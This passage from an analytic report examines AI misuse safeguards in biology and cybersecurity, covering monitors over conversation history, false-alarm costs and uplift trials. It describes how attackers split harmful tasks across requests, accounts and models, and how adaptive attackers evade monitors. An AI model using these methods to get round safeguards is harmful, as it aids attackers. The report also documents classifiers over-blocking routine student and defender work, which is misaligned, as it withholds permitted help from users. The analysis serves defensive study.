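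Biological projects move more slowly. Someone has to obtain materials and equipment, learn to handle them and wait for results, and a written answer that looks right can still fail in the laboratory. When OpenAI mapped out how an attacker might use ChatGPT agent, it concluded that the person would have to keep returning to the model for "weeks or months", and each return is another chance to notice them. A novice who is stuck also has to describe what went wrong, which may reveal more about the project than the original question did.

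Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, considers this finding critical to OpenAI's safety system. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran describes OpenAI as looking for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. OpenAI's monitors still check every turn of every conversation, so in practice it does both.

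A request for biological knowledge can also be split into harmless-looking questions, as the 50 questions show, but the answers leave a biological attacker much further from doing harm than working code leaves a cyber attacker. Like biological projects, chemical ones need materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so the same reasoning should apply to them, but none of the research described here tests it.

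OpenAI lists combining harmless information across sessions as a remaining risk in biology. It rates the risk as low because novices in its tests gained little from the model. But those tests were 60-minute quizzes, which are too short to show what someone could piece together over several weeks.

### Monitors that read the whole history

The natural response is to let the monitor see more than one exchange. Pramod and colleagues retested the sequential monitor, a model proposed by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues in 2025 that rereads the conversation after each new message and judges the requests together. They used 582 harmful tasks from the 2025 work, each split into three to thirteen parts, and about as many harmless ones. The sequential monitor caught 96% of the harmful conversations, compared with 78% for a monitor that saw only the current message.

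Both monitors were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, far more than a company could accept on a popular product. Anthropic's limit for two of its CBRN systems was 0.1%. Most badly timed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The team also made versions of the transcripts in which the AI agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the underlying models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these, even though there was no harm to prevent.

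Those transcripts were fixed in advance, so nobody in them was trying to fool the monitor. Brown and colleagues considered an attacker who adapts. They first tested whether a standard filter that reads one request at a time could tell parts of refused questions from parts of questions that models answer freely. It ranked the harmful part higher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on examples of the same attack raised this to 76%.

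They then applied the filter to each user's history. The simplest method is to check the last hundred or so requests, but an attacker can push the revealing ones out of that range by asking many harmless questions. So the team kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model assess them together. Ranking accuracy rose from 71% to 86% with a large model, but only from 76% to 79% with a small one. Enough harmless requests still increased false alarms for every version they tried.

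This research doesn't show whether split-up tasks are easier to catch in biology than in cyber. Brown and colleagues report their main attack results for biology alone and don't break down detection by domain. Pramod and colleagues' main results pool many kinds of harm, and Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested only programming tasks.

### A defender's calculation

Some invented figures show what a developer gains by adding up weak signals. Suppose a harmful task has 20 parts, and the classifier flags each part 5% of the time. It flags a harmless user's requests 1% of the time. If the flags are independent, the chances of at least one flag over 20 requests are:

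attacker: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

harmless user: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A classifier that misses 95% of the parts therefore flags at least one part of almost two-thirds of the tasks. But a developer that banned people after one flag would ban nearly one harmless user in five. The developer could wait for more flags before acting, and how well that works depends on how long the project runs.

| Requests | Flags needed | Attackers caught | Harmless users caught |
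|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 20 | 2 | 26% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1 | Over 99.9% | 87% |
| 200 | 6 | 94% | 1.6% |

Over 20 requests, a limit high enough to spare harmless users misses most attackers. Over 200, the attacker averages ten flags and the harmless user two, so a limit of six separates them well. This is the best argument for expecting account monitoring to work better in biology, if biological misuse takes months of questions. That limit would still catch 1.6% of harmless users, or 16,000 in a million, so the count is better suited to choosing which accounts to review than to banning users automatically.

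If a safeguard first flags the twentieth request, the attacker already has the answers to the other nineteen. In cyber, the program may be almost finished by then, whereas in biology much of the laboratory work could still remain.

The flags are unlikely to be independent. One person writes all the parts, on related subjects, so a style of asking that gets one part past the classifier will probably work for the others. In the extreme case, the classifier flags everything from one attacker in 20 and nothing from the other 19. It still flags 5% of parts on average, but the chance that an attacker gets at least one flag is also 5%, rather than the 64% expected if the flags were independent.

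Flags also cluster among certain harmless users. Most people will never set off a cyber classifier, while a penetration tester may do so every day. Waiting for six flags before acting protects someone who is flagged by chance during one week, but not the tester.

### Several accounts, several models

If the attacker spreads the 20 parts evenly over five accounts, the chance of a flag somewhere is still 64%, but the developer sees five short histories instead of one long one. The chance that at least one account collects two or more flags is only about 7%, down from 26% with a single account. OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT agent included measures to catch one person using several accounts, but OpenAI has not published how well they work.

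A monitor can also try to link requests by their content alone, regardless of account. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to turn each request into a list of numbers, so that parts of the same harmful task come out close together even when they share few words. The system blocks a new request if it is close enough to an earlier one. A second model, without this training, recognises near-copies of earlier requests and repeats the earlier decision, so that popular harmless questions aren't mistaken for an attack.

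The team tested TwinGate on data from a collection of 3.62 million requests with 8,681 harmful tasks hidden among them. TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of the harmful tasks in the test set while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor based on the 2025 sequential design blocked more than 10% of the harmless requests. Even when attackers knew exactly how TwinGate worked, at most 18% of their attacks succeeded.

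Four months later, some of the same researchers reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies, including TwinGate, on 91 of their split-up programming tasks, mixed with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A policy could block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either let the attacks through or exceeded those limits.

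Most of the difference is probably due to what the harmless users wanted. In the TwinGate test, they mostly wanted different things from the attackers, so two requests with a similar purpose were good evidence of an attack. In the later test, an honest programmer wanted the same piece as the attacker, so similarity was not evidence of an attack.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues also worked out the best that any monitor could do in this position. They assumed that attackers and honest users alike arrive through new accounts that the service can't link. To stop a task, the monitor has to block at least one piece the attacker can't do without, and it does least damage by choosing the piece that the fewest honest people ask for. Let D be the number of honest requests for these rarest pieces, added up over all the tasks, and let B be the number of honest requests the monitor may block. If it protects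 against every task equally, the lowest possible rate of successful attacks is:

attack success = 1 − B / D

In the study's data, the monitor would have to block 1,998 of the 11,393 matched requests, or 17.5%, to stop every attack. If it could block only 1% of them, or about 114, the attacker would still succeed about 94% of the time, even without retrying. In a separate test, a program that learned only from which requests got through raised its success rate to 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

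As with the virologists' requests, an overall false positive rate would hide most of this cost if few users ask for such code.

The formula also suggests why biology might be easier to defend. OpenAI identified critical steps in its biological scenarios, where failure would badly delay an attacker or make them give up. If few honest people need help with one of these steps, D is small, and refusing to help with it affects few of them. Many pieces of a cyberattack, by contrast, are ordinary code that many programmers want. Some of the critical steps in biology may be common laboratory techniques, in which case the advantage disappears. Nobody has published a figure for D in biology, so this remains a plausible guess.

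An attacker who uses several companies' models is even harder to spot. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the weak, unmonitored model planned the work and assembled the answers, and the guarded model received only the parts. If an attacker split the parts between two guarded models, each company would have only half of them. To connect the halves, the companies would have to compare what their users ask. Anthropic has called for more sharing of threat information, but pooling customers' conversations would go much further than exchanging reports on known attackers.

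### What monitoring over time costs

Monitoring over time therefore helps most against a long project run from one account, which is what OpenAI expects in biology, and least against a short coding task run from several accounts. In either case, it can connect only requests that have been stored.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that checking each interaction and discarding it at once is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that the rule overrode contracts that promised to keep nothing, and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic told customers it would log every time a person looked at the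 data. Many companies in regulated industries still found the models difficult to use on those terms.

OpenAI had the opposite problem. It had promised some business customers that it would keep none of their data, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its safety systems for them checked each interaction separately. Both companies have since designed ways to look for patterns without their own staff reading the conversations. OpenAI's system identifies only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and sends alerts to their staff. While Anthropic builds this system, it is giving eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, which makes it less likely to notice when they split up a harmful task.

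These designs remove much of the privacy objection for large companies, but they may be worse at finding a split-up task. An alert to the customer is useful if a thief has stolen an employee's password, but not if the customer is the attacker. Neither announcement explains how the system would connect accounts at different organisations, or how often it raises false alarms.

Thirty days is also short compared with the timelines in OpenAI's biological scenarios. If someone spread a project over three months, their first requests would be deleted before they made the last ones. Sun, Li and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which the attacker waits for the monitor's memory to fill up. By merging similar requests, they kept most of TwinGate's accuracy even when its memory could hold only a quarter of the traffic.

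A provider could also delete the conversations and keep only a score for each account, similar to the strikes OpenAI gave accounts for suspicious cyber activity. A score reveals less about the user than a transcript does. But once the text is deleted, reviewers can't check whether an old strike was a mistake, and a security researcher who keeps an account for years will collect many strikes.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its cyber monitors more context across conversations for users it already considers high risk. Most customers avoid the extra scrutiny, which reduces false alarms. An attacker whose requests have all looked harmless so far also avoids it, unless OpenAI considers the account high risk for some other reason.

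## What false alarms cost legitimate users

Attackers send so few of a chatbot's requests that most of the people a misuse classifier blocks are doing nothing wrong. The number of legitimate users it blocks depends partly on how many ask about the same subjects as attackers, so it varies between domains even when the classifier is equally accurate in each.

Suppose a general chatbot handles a million exchanges, ten of which are harmful in each domain. In each domain, the classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Harmless exchanges about cyber make up 5% of the traffic, those about biology 2% and those about chemistry 0.5%. These figures are illustrative.

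| Domain | Harmless exchanges on the subject | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 50,000 | 500 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| Biology | 20,000 | 200 | 9.5 | 4.5% |
| Chemistry | 5,000 | 50 | 9.5 | 16% |

A reviewer would read about 54 flagged cyber exchanges for every harmful one, but only about six in chemistry. To reduce cyber false alarms to 50, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate there from 1% to 0.1%.

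The comparison assumes that attackers are equally common in each domain. With 100 harmful cyber exchanges per million instead of ten, 16% of cyber flags would be correct, the same share as in chemistry. The developer could justify its flags more easily, but the classifier would still interrupt 500 harmless exchanges.

A chemist's request is as likely to set off a false alarm as a programmer's. But there are fewer chemists to complain, so a developer that relies on complaints may take longer to notice a fault in its chemistry rules.

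### What the published rates count

The lowest published rates are for Anthropic's CBRN classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2026 system refused 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers.

Comparing the two figures overstates what the new design achieved. The 0.38% was an increase measured on a small sample, with rules that covered only chemical weapons. A re-tuned version of the older design, with rules for all of CBRN, refused just 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final one.

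The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It includes correct flags as well as false alarms, and it averages over all users, most of whom never ask about anything close to a weapon. If 2% of exchanges concerned biology or chemistry, and all the flags fell on those, blocking flagged exchanges would have removed 2.5% of the answers on those subjects.

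At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain one exchange or several hundred. If a typical session had ten exchanges and the flags were independent, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.5% of exchanges, ten times the rate for the CBRN system. A higher rate is unsurprising because Fable 5's safeguards also covered cyber and had a deliberately wide safety margin.

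Outside testers triggered the safeguards more often. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from two companies that evaluate models. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on roughly 8% of tasks in a ten-test index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results are compatible with Anthropic's 5%, because most sessions involve neither biology nor cybersecurity.

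Most of the rates for later versions are relative. In a single announcement, Anthropic describes the change in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its coding tool. These are different quantities because an intervention can be correct. The baseline is the "previous safeguards on Fable 5". If those include the stricter classifier of June 2026, part of the improvement may only have reversed an earlier increase.

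Pogorelec's early figures for Fable 5.2 showed a further 60% drop in blocked cyber requests and a 40% drop in blocked biology requests. Together with the earlier 60% cut, the cyber drop would leave about 16% of the original number. This is a rough estimate, because the earlier figure counts interventions per coding session and the new one counts requests across several products. Without a starting rate, a security team can't use either figure to estimate how often it will be interrupted.

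A false alarm rate also means little without the miss rate at the same threshold, because a developer can eliminate false alarms by switching the classifier off. OpenAI reports both for SecureBio's biology test. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra answered about half as many requests that it should have refused, but left nearly five times as many benign requests unanswered.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also reports both kinds of error. Its method adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to assess the conversation by stating whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. The comparison does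 not include harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

Self-assessment is a monitoring tool, so when it flags a user by mistake, a reviewer loses some time and the user loses some privacy, but the user still gets an answer. A 1% false positive rate would be very disruptive if every flag blocked an answer.

| Safeguard | False alarms or interventions | Misses reported for the same system |
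|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | 4.4% of machine-written jailbreaks succeeded |
| CBRN classifiers, 2026 | 0.05% of production traffic refused | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Fable 5 at launch, all domains | Under 5% of sessions | Automated attacker completed 5.4% of cyber tasks |
| Fable 5 biology, August 2026 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No figure in the announcement |
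| Fable 5.1 cyber | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session | None on Anthropic's own harmful examples |
| GPT-6 Astra biology | 4.7% of benign test requests unanswered | 17.1% of requests it should refuse answered |
| Self-assessment on Fable 5 | 1% false positive rate | 22% of a stronger classifier's flags |

Fable 5.1's perfect score on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests cannot show whether the looser safeguards let slightly more through, because the test is now too easy. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that the classifiers "fully saturate" it. According to the same document, Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards block less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's do, but they do not catch every harmful request to search compiled programs for flaws.

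### The August 2026 biology update

In testing, Anthropic found an 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks, the largest reduction in any of these announcements. The launch version blocked almost all biology queries, so the new one presumably still triggered fallbacks on about 15% of them, assuming the mix of questions stayed the same.

How much this helped students depends on which questions make up the 15% still blocked. When Anthropic repeated the figure in September, it described an 85% drop for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If so, the classifier might still block about one in seven of the student questions it blocked before. If the 15% came mostly from virologists and drug designers, whose work the rules still covered, students would hardly notice the classifier any more.

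Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It gave no percentage, so outsiders cannot tell whether allowing more questions from students and patients also let more dangerous ones through. When rules carefully describe what is harmless, attackers can imitate it, but a request that looks like a question about a blood test is unlikely to get much help with a weapon.

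### Who loses time and work

Security staff complained almost immediately. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5's safeguards automatically rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Incident response means finding out how an intruder got in, removing them and repairing the damage. Anthropic lists incident response, log analysis and threat hunting as benign, and says that any blocks on such work are probably false positives. Lee's complaint is therefore about errors in applying Anthropic's policy rather than about the policy itself.

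Programmers can set off a cyber classifier even when they don't think of their work as security. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo told TechCrunch that asking Fable to "write secure code" was enough to trigger a switch to the weaker model, even though secure coding is on Anthropic's benign list. If programmers learn to leave out the word "secure" to get better service, the classifier will have discouraged a habit that makes software harder to attack.

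Anthropic later measured this problem on real traffic by sampling cyber-related sessions from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and using a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Because the sample came from users of older models, it may underrepresent defenders with the hardest problems, who have the most reason to want Fable.

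For students and patients, the clearest evidence is a small test from June 2026, before the biology update. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, published under a pseudonym, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
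| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The safeguards blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions per subject, a gap of four questions could easily be chance. The overall block rate of 36% also depends on the choice of subjects, and would be 57% without the three that have nothing to do with the safeguards.

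The result for computer security appears to contradict Vals AI, which saw nearly all its cybersecurity questions refused. This is probably because the exam questions ask for facts about security, while Vals AI's tests involve more practical work. A biology classifier that blocks by subject will block an exam question, whereas Anthropic's cyber rules concern what the user is trying to do. The cyber sample is also too small to rule out a problem. If the true block rate were 18%, 15 questions in a row would get through about one time in twenty.

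The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking of everyday biology had become a running joke by August. It quotes one observer as saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". It also reports complaints that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task.

Drug researchers have a different problem because the rules cover molecular design, so most of their blocked requests are not false alarms. In Anthropic's protein-design test, nearly half of the designs that Mythos 5.1 produced for 12 targets worked in the laboratory, compared with the usual 10–15%. A laboratory testing 100 designs might therefore get close to 50 usable ones with access to Mythos 5.1, instead of 10 to 15. Anthropic does not say how well the fallback model does at this task, so the loss to a blocked researcher could be smaller.

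There is less evidence about industrial chemists, but the exam test suggests that they had trouble too. One of the nine blocked chemistry questions asked how many phases (such as solid, liquid and gas) can coexist in a mixture of three components. Engineers use the rule behind that question to design equipment that separates chemicals. Another blocked question was about infrared spectroscopy, a standard way to identify a substance. It isn't clear whether the chemistry rules or the very broad biology rules caused these blocks. If it was the biology rules, the August update may have fixed some of them as a side effect.

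### When a weaker model is good enough

A fallback to a weaker model does a user little harm if that model can do the job just as well. Opus 4.8 can explain natural selection, so a student whose question about it is sent to that model loses only a few seconds. But a researcher whose work needs the stronger model may lose the whole benefit of having access to it.

How much a user loses by using an older model depends on the task, even within cyber. In a test based on open-source software, Anthropic asked models to find a flaw and then build an attack on it. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and the older Opus 5 in 79.4%, so a defender who only wanted to find flaws would lose nothing by using Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets and Opus 5 on only four. On a set of known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5.1 wrote 245 working exploits in 250 attempts and Opus 5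 wrote 131.

A penetration tester who has to prove that a flaw is dangerous would notice that gap. When Fable 5.1 blocks people's security work, Anthropic recommends Opus 5, which has looser safeguards for verified users. Those who aren't verified usually get Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs nearly identically to that model on cyber tasks.

This is hard to avoid, because a better fallback model would help intruders as well as penetration testers. For everyday questions, a developer can make the fallback as good as it likes without that conflict.

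Counting all false alarms equally is therefore misleading. Suppose a classifier blocks 900 everyday questions, each causing 1 unit of harm to users, and 100 professional requests, each causing 50. The total harm is 5,900 units. If the developer fixes 850 of the everyday blocks, it can truthfully report 85% fewer blocks, but the total harm falls by only about 14%, to 5,050. These figures are invented, but the August update had a similar pattern. It mostly unblocked everyday questions, which Opus 5 could already answer well, and left professional research with the weaker model.

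Some blocks harm users more than a weaker answer would, because they stop the work altogether. In the pseudonymous exam test, the coding tool returned an error for each blocked question instead of passing it to Opus 4.8. The test's author warns that one error can halt a larger job in which several AI agents work together. Anthropic saw the same effect when it ran OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened.

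A low false alarm rate can still stop many long jobs. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm and any alarm stops the job, about 18% of 200-step jobs will fail. A chat user with the same classifier would hardly ever notice the false alarms.

Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, give a rough measure of the total effect. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap, though some of it may be chance. Vals AI dealt with the same issue by publishing two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included the fallback model's answers, which is closer to what a chat user experiences. The other counted every refusal as a failure, which is closer to what happens to an automated job that stops at the first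 error.

Delay matters most when someone else can exploit it. Once a flaw becomes public, attackers can start looking for systems that still have it. Suppose a company has 500 vulnerable machines, and attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of breaking into each one. If a blocked request delays the repair by three days, the company should expect 1.5 additional break-ins. A three-day delay in a biology student's homework harms nobody else. In drug research, a few days rarely matter, but months without a useful tool could postpone a treatment for everyone who needs it.

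### The argument over wide safety margins

Anthropic defends its wide margins mainly by saying they let it release Fable 5 sooner, because waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Even a biologist whose every request went to a weaker model lost very little compared with waiting, because they would have had only the weaker model during the delay. Programmers, lawyers and everyone else got the new model earlier.

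This is a good argument for a temporary margin, but it gets weaker with time. The alternative at launch was not having Fable 5, but after a few months it is having Fable 5 with a better classifier that Anthropic has finished. Most biology research was still off limits in November, five months after the launch. By then, Anthropic had to defend the restriction with a separate argument, that the research itself was too risky to open to everyone.

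Anthropic also argues that blocking a margin of probably harmless requests limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks make a request look only slightly more innocent than it is. That may be enough to get a harmful request past a classifier that blocks only clearly harmful ones, but with a margin, the disguised request may still fall within the range the classifier blocks.

That protection can subject legitimate users to many more false alarms. In the earlier bell-curve illustration, where harmful requests scored 4 on average and harmless ones 0, the classifier caught 95% of harmful requests and flagged 0.9% of harmless ones. A disguise that lowered the harmful scores by one point would reduce the catch rate to about 74%. The developer could restore it to 95% by lowering the threshold by one point, but the classifier would then flag 8.8% of harmless requests, almost ten times as many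 as before.

Critics of the cyber margin object that blocking defenders is itself dangerous. A flaw that defenders miss stays in the software, and an attacker with another model may find it later. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning in its support for responsible disclosure. The objection is strongest when a margin blocks something attackers can easily get elsewhere, because the block then delays defenders but barely hinders attackers.

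A wider margin makes people safer overall only if it prevents more damage than the blocked defenders would have prevented. As an invented example, suppose that widening the margin stops one more attacker, who would have done $1 million of damage, but also blocks 1,000 more defenders. If one in 500 of those defenders would have fixed a vulnerability that later leads to $1 million of damage, the wider margin prevents $1 million of damage and causes $2 million. But if the fallback model still helps to fix nine of every ten such vulnerabilities, the wider margin causes only $200,000 of damage and is worth having. Nobody has published real figures for either the damage prevented or the damage caused.

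Anthropic's changes to Fable 5.1 suggest that it took the objection seriously where a fallback was least justified. It began letting everyone use the model to find flaws in source code, the task at which Opus 5 had already matched it in the open-source test. It continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic describes in the system card as more commonly an attacker's technique. Some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs, as Anthropic acknowledges, and they still lose access.

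Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for the older Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable in cyber. If developers keep following this policy, each improvement in a model's ability to protect software will bring more false alarms for people trying to use that ability, unless the classifiers improve at least as fast.

A wide margin is easier to justify in biology, where the worst attack could do far more damage. If the additional attacker in the example could cause $1 billion of harm, the margin would be worthwhile even if blocking 1,000 researchers cost $100 million. But this depends on how much the model would have helped the attacker. If the attacker could have caused the same harm with a textbook and an older model, the block would prevent no harm, and the researchers would still bear the cost.

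## How well the model's help to an attacker can be measured

Blocking an answer prevents little harm when the attacker can get it elsewhere. A safeguard's value therefore depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what the attacker could do without it. Uplift is easier to measure in some domains than in others.

The earlier rule for setting a threshold, C / (C + H), already includes uplift as part of H, the average harm from answering a harmful request:

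H = (attacker's success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage from a successful attack

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of damage, C, and a successful attack does a million. If the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, H is 10,000, and the developer should block requests with a probability of harm above about 0.01%. If the model raises it only to 1.1%, H is 1,000 and the threshold is about 0.1%. If the model adds nothing, H is zero and there is no reason to block. A tenfold error in estimating uplift therefore makes the threshold wrong by a factor of ten. For simplicity, this example assumes the model gives all its help in one answer.

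### Written tests in biology

Researchers measure uplift in biology with controlled trials in which one group gets a model and the other only the internet. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a frontier model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

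Odds are the number of successes per failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. The ratio would imply a success rate of about 20% with a model if 5% of the internet group had succeeded, and about 82% if 50% had.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked either only with models or only without them. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers was roughly three and a half times as high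 with models.

On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1% and expert virologists 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so novices with models may not know more than virologists. Models gave no advantage on only one test, a long virology design task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues had given all participants the key paper for this task, and the internet group scored 58.2% against 53.4% for the group with models. An omitted instruction and some refusals by the models complicate that result. Still, it fits the idea that much of the models' help was in finding the right source, which would be of little use to an attacker who already had it.

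Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials closer to the problem an attacker faces. Participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, which Anthropic attributes to weaker models.

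OpenAI's study of ChatGPT agent, by contrast, found little or no uplift. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took one quiz with the agent and one without. On the abrin quiz, people with the agent averaged 50.5% and those without it 44.7%. On the anthrax quiz, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%.

OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it defined as a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person using the agent would outscore about 73% of those without it. The results make such a large effect unlikely, but the margins of error on the abrin scores allow a gain of up to about 15 percentage points.

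The participants used a version of the product with its safeguards on, so the quizzes measured the model and its safeguards together. A low score could mean that the model could offer little help or that the safeguards blocked that help. To measure how much harm a safeguard prevents, a developer would need a third group using the model without safeguards.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The team gave them goals but no protocols, and randomly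 assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models with safety classifiers turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, people with models were also more likely to reach that step. A statistical analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

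That range is too wide to set a threshold. In the earlier example, attackers without the model succeeded 1% of the time. If the model multiplied that rate by 0.74, the low end of the range, it would be hindering attackers and the developer should block nothing. If it multiplied the rate by 2.62, the high end, the developer should block any request with a probability of harm above about 0.006%.

| Study | What participants did | Internet only | With a model |
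|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Wrote a virology protocol | Baseline | Odds 4.7 times higher |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | About 5% correct | Just over 17% correct |
| OpenAI | Took a quiz on abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| OpenAI | Took a quiz on anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Grew cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

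### Why writing and laboratory work give different answers

Chance may explain part of the gap. If the internet group's accuracy was 5%, the low end of the range from Zhang, Knight and colleagues corresponds to about 2.4 times as many correct answers as that group gave. That is just inside the laboratory trial's range for a typical task.

A test's time limit probably also affects how much uplift it finds. Suppose a novice with a model can write a good protocol in an hour, while one with only a search engine needs a week. A one-day test would show large uplift, but in an eight-week trial both would finish a protocol, and the first would be only a week ahead. The laboratory results partly fit this pattern. In the DNA assembly task, people with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right ones.

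Small errors also matter more in a laboratory. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences or ingredients. A grader can give partial credit for an answer with one wrong ingredient, but an experiment with the same error may fail completely. Many test questions also come from experts, who know the right terms and what to ask. A novice with a failing culture may not know which detail matters or notice that the model's advice is wrong.

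Some skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But a lack of hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than people assume, at least for simple work. More than half the internet group grew cells, more than the team expected. In a 2024 pilot with eight people and basic protocols, Anthropic saw no uplift because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

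Results also conflict on whether people who use a model more do better. AISI reports that novices who interacted more with a model during difficult laboratory work were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant link in cell culture. Neither finding is strong evidence of whether using the model more affects success, because motivated people may both ask more questions and work harder, while people who are stuck may ask more questions and still fail.

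Tests that use only novices may miss the people a model helps most. Seven biosecurity experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it would be particularly useful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement. The experts also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months, though someone with more experience would catch more of them.

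All these results are from 2025 or earlier. Participants in the laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and several generations of stronger models have followed. The trial is better evidence that written tests can exaggerate uplift than that the models of late 2026 provide little uplift.

### Checking cyber success by machine

Cyber tests are easier to score. In a capture-the-flag test, the model has to retrieve a short piece of text, the flag, hidden in a computer system. In other tests, it has to make a vulnerable program run a chosen command. Software can check either result immediately, so a developer can repeat a test many times and rerun it on each new model.

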